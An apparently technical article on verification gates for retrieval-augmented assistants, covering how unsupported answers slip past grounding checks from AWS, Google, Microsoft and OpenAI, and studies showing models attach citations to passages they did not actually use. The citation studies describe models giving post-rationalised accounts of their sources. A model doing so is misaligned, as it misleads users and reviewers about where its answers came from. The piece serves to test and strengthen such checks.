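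Default settings can also keep a check from running. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway component that sends text to Amazon's guardrails and by default checks only the user's input. Amazon runs its grounding check only on the model's output, so with these defaults the check would never run. Microsoft's groundedness check is available only for streamed answers, so it can't catch errors in other answers.

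A developer can catch most of these faults by sending a known unsupported answer through the live system after every settings change and confirming that it doesn't reach the user's screen. A second test should switch the verifier off and confirm that the system abstains. Both tests take little effort, but they cover only the paths the developer thinks to try.

A bad answer can bypass the gate when the pipeline skips retrieval. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* describes an optional feature that predicts, from 0 to 1, how much a question would benefit from a web search. By default, it searches only at 0.7 or above. A request for a guacamole recipe scores 0.55, so the model can answer without searching. If the application calls its verifier only when there are passages to compare, it will release that answer unchecked. Requiring a search for every question prevents this, but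 adds cost and delay to questions that don't need one.

### Part of the answer goes unchecked

An application has to shorten or divide any answer longer than the service's limit. If it sends only the first 5,000 characters to Amazon, the rest is not checked. Dividing a 12,000-character answer into three parts covers all of it but requires three checks.

Google's service sensibly exempts sentences such as "Here is what I found." from checking, since no source could support them. But a sentence such as "This applies to you too" can look like filler and still make a claim. A developer can have people read a sample of the exempted sentences, or require a check for any sentence that mentions the user, a number or a condition. The second option will sometimes block an answer because of a harmless remark.

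An answer can pass on its overall score even if it contains unsupported sentences and the service judges every sentence correctly. With Google's score, a gate at 0.65 would probably release a ten-sentence answer with three unsupported sentences. Developers can turn on the optional sentence scores and require every sentence to pass, but long answers will then fail more often.

Pipelines that use a language model to split answers into claims can lose some of the claims. The splitter might extract the pro rata share from "Part-time staff get a pro rata share after one year of service" and drop the one-year condition. If it misses 3% of claims, independently, an answer with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one that the verifier never receives. The application can compare the extracted claims with the original text and send any leftover words to the verifier as well. This adds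 checks, and the verifier will reject some harmless leftover phrases.

An answer can also mislead without stating anything false. Suppose an employee in her third week asks whether she can take parental leave this year, and the assistant replies, "Send the leave form to your manager 30 days before you want to start." The procedures page supports this sentence, but the reply implies that she is entitled to leave, and nothing in the evidence shows that she is.

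A verifier that receives only the answer and the evidence can't detect this implication. Google's service has this limitation because it doesn't take the question as an input, and it would have the same difficulty with the answer "Yes". One remedy is to have a language model write out what the user would conclude from the question and answer together, in this case "An employee in her third week can take parental leave this year", and check that statement too. This requires another model call, and the model may write a conclusion that no user would draw, which would block a good answer.

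### The verifier reads different evidence

The generator and the verifier do not always receive the same passages. OpenAI's hallucination check compares the answer with a document store that the developer names, regardless of which passages the generator used. The Azure groundedness check that LangChain documents gathers its sources from the conversation by default, including system content, tool outputs and annotations on the model's responses.

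Extra evidence can make a bad answer pass. Suppose the employee earlier asked how much leave other companies offer, and a web search returned "12 weeks is typical". If the assistant later answers "12 weeks" to a question about her own company, the old search result may still be among the verifier's sources and make the answer look supported. A verifier given only the current policy passages would reject the answer.

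Missing evidence can also let a bad answer through. If the application sends the verifier only the passage that the answer cites, the verifier can't detect that two other passages contradict it. A document may also change after the generator reads it but before the verifier does.

The usual fix is to save the exact text that the generator received, pass that text to the verifier and store it with the answer and the score. LangChain's check lets a developer replace the default source selection with a custom function. Saving only links is not enough, because the source links that Google supplies with web-search answers work for up to 30 days, and a reviewer who investigates a complaint two months later might not be able to recover what the generator read. Full logs take up storage, and if the passages contain personal data, the company also has to control who can read them and how long it keeps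 them.

A separate source can still be useful as an additional check. A verifier whose store holds only current, approved policies can reject an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated passage. OpenAI cautions that the store's quality and relevance strongly affect the results. Someone also has to keep the store complete, because the verifier would reject true answers that the store does not cover.

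### The evidence is wrong

In the parental-leave example, the verifier correctly accepted "12 weeks" because the old handbook supports it. Google Cloud says its answer-generation service likewise treats the texts in a request as factual and does not check their authenticity.

The problem appears to be common once bad documents enter the evidence. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, one superseded document spoiled about a third of two models' correct answers. The researchers added the document deliberately, so the result does not show how often users encounter one. In the audit of a medical system based on European cardiology guidelines, about one in seven flagged answers involved a disagreement between sources, which gives some idea of how often sources disagree.

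Someone who can edit the document collection can also plant false text, and a gate that checks only for support will accept answers based on it.

Evidence can be one-sided even when every passage is accurate. If a user asks "Why do part-time staff get only 12 weeks?", the search may favour documents that use the same words and miss the notice that abolished the rule. A second search that leaves out the "12 weeks" might find it. This adds retrieval and gives the system more conflicts to resolve, and it will abstain on some of them.

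Checking the age and authority of each source requires information that the passage may not contain. Passage 3 has no date, so even a careful reading would not show that it is obsolete. The document system has to record when each policy took effect, what replaced it and who approved it. The retriever can then exclude replaced versions before they reach the generator.

Attaching this information may not be enough. Google's service accepts labels such as author and title with each text, and a developer could add the date. But the service counts a claim as supported if any one text backs it, so the old handbook would still support "12 weeks". The application needs its own rule that a current policy overrides a replaced one.

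Such records need continuous upkeep, and errors in them can be very harmful. In the internet-standards test by Shah and colleagues, one wrong record made Gemini 3.1 Pro miss nearly all the outdated answers that it had otherwise caught. Excluding every old document can also remove terms that still apply, because an employee whose leave began before the policy changed may still be entitled to the old terms.

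### The answer is supported but does not help

AWS illustrates this problem with a source text that names the capitals of the United Kingdom and Japan. A user asks for the capital of Japan, and the model replies, "The capital of UK is London." The source fully supports the reply. Amazon's check would give it a high grounding score and a low relevance score, and the developer can set a separate threshold for each. Google's service does not receive the question, so it would give the reply a high support score, and nothing else in the result would show that the reply doesn't answer the question.

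In a less obvious AWS example, a bank customer asks what it costs to use a checking account, and the answer gives the late-payment charge on a credit card. The answer comes from the right document and is about charges, so a reader in a hurry might accept it.

A relevant answer can still fail to be useful. "Part-time staff get parental leave" is relevant to a question about how much leave they get, and the policy supports it, but it doesn't give the amount. *Copying Is Not Grounding* showed in experiments that generators trained on a support score learn to write such sentences. Under Amazon's chunk rule, a long and mostly irrelevant response can also pass the check because one chunk is relevant.

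A stricter test is to give another model only the question and the answer, and ask it to extract what the user wanted to know. If the user asked how much parental leave part-time staff get, the model could not extract an amount from "Part-time staff get parental leave", so the system would reject or revise the answer. This test requires another model call for each answer. It also needs an exception for honest abstentions, because "The policy does not cover this" contains no amount either.

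Every added check rejects some good answers. If a support check and a relevance check each accept 90% of good answers and err independently, only 81% pass both. Developers should therefore measure coverage with both thresholds in place instead of setting each one separately.

### The citation was added afterwards

Users often judge an answer by its citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also retrieved and influenced the statement. If a model answers from memory and then looks for a matching passage, which the paper calls post-rationalisation, the citation may be correct but is not faithful.

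Some systems are designed to write the answer first and find sources for it in a separate step. Google's check-grounding service can add citations to any text, including text written by a person. Its citations therefore show where a reader can find support for the answer, but not how the writer arrived at it.

Other generators write citations together with the answer, and Wallat and colleagues tested whether these citations are faithful. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. After the model answered a question from five passages, they added a short phrase from a cited statement to a different passage and asked again. When they added the phrase to a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, the model cited that passage in 57% of the cases where it repeated the phrase. When they added it to a random passage, the figure was 12%.

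In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the extra words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

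They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to a relevant passage that the model had not cited before.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
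| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training agents to answer correctly did not make their citations detectably more faithful. R-Search's citations were less faithful than the original model's on all four sets, though only the RAGTruth difference was statistically significant. The training rewards did not depend on whether an agent cited the right passage. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and the agents worked from fixed passages instead of searching as they had in training.

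The control matters most when the added words go into a passage that the answer already cites for something else. The Qwen model cited such passages for the statement in question 11–20% of the time. Counting citations anywhere in the new answer raises the figure to 79–90%, but this overstates post-rationalisation, because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited every time without the added words.

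The control does not explain the gap between 57% and 14% on Natural Questions, because taking the words out of a previously uncited passage restores the original input, so the control rate there is zero. Counting only answers that repeat the phrase explains some of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan found that 60–74% of answers repeated the phrase even without added words, so this filter might raise 14% to at most about 23%. The rest probably comes from the different model, its citation procedure and the choice of phrases.

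Both figures measure how easily a citation moves after someone edits a passage, not the share of citations that are unfaithful in ordinary use. An answer written from memory would also be unfaithful if its citation did not move, but the test would miss it. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the edited passage contains words from the claim, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction to use the passages. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this happened.

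A gate that compares the answer with all the passages would accept the Ledger answer with either citation, because one of the passages supports it. Comparing each sentence only with the passage it cites would catch citations that do not support their sentences, but it takes more verifier calls. It would also reject "a pro rata share of 16 weeks" if the generator cited only passage 1 or passage 2, so the generator must be able to cite both.

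A developer can test whether the generator used a source by changing the relevant fact in the cited passage and generating the answer again. Wallat and colleagues argue that if the citation was faithful, the model should then change its statement or rely on something else, such as another document or its memory. The test needs at least one extra generation per citation, so it suits periodic checks on a sample better than a check on every answer.

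Citing a correct passage that the generator did not use does little harm if the reader only needs to confirm the answer. It is more harmful when the generator has learned a wrong answer and cites the one passage that agrees with it. For example, if it learned "12 weeks" from other companies' policies, it can cite the old handbook and ignore both current passages. A verifier that reads only the cited passage will find full support, so the gate also needs to check whether the answer conflicts with passages it does not cite.
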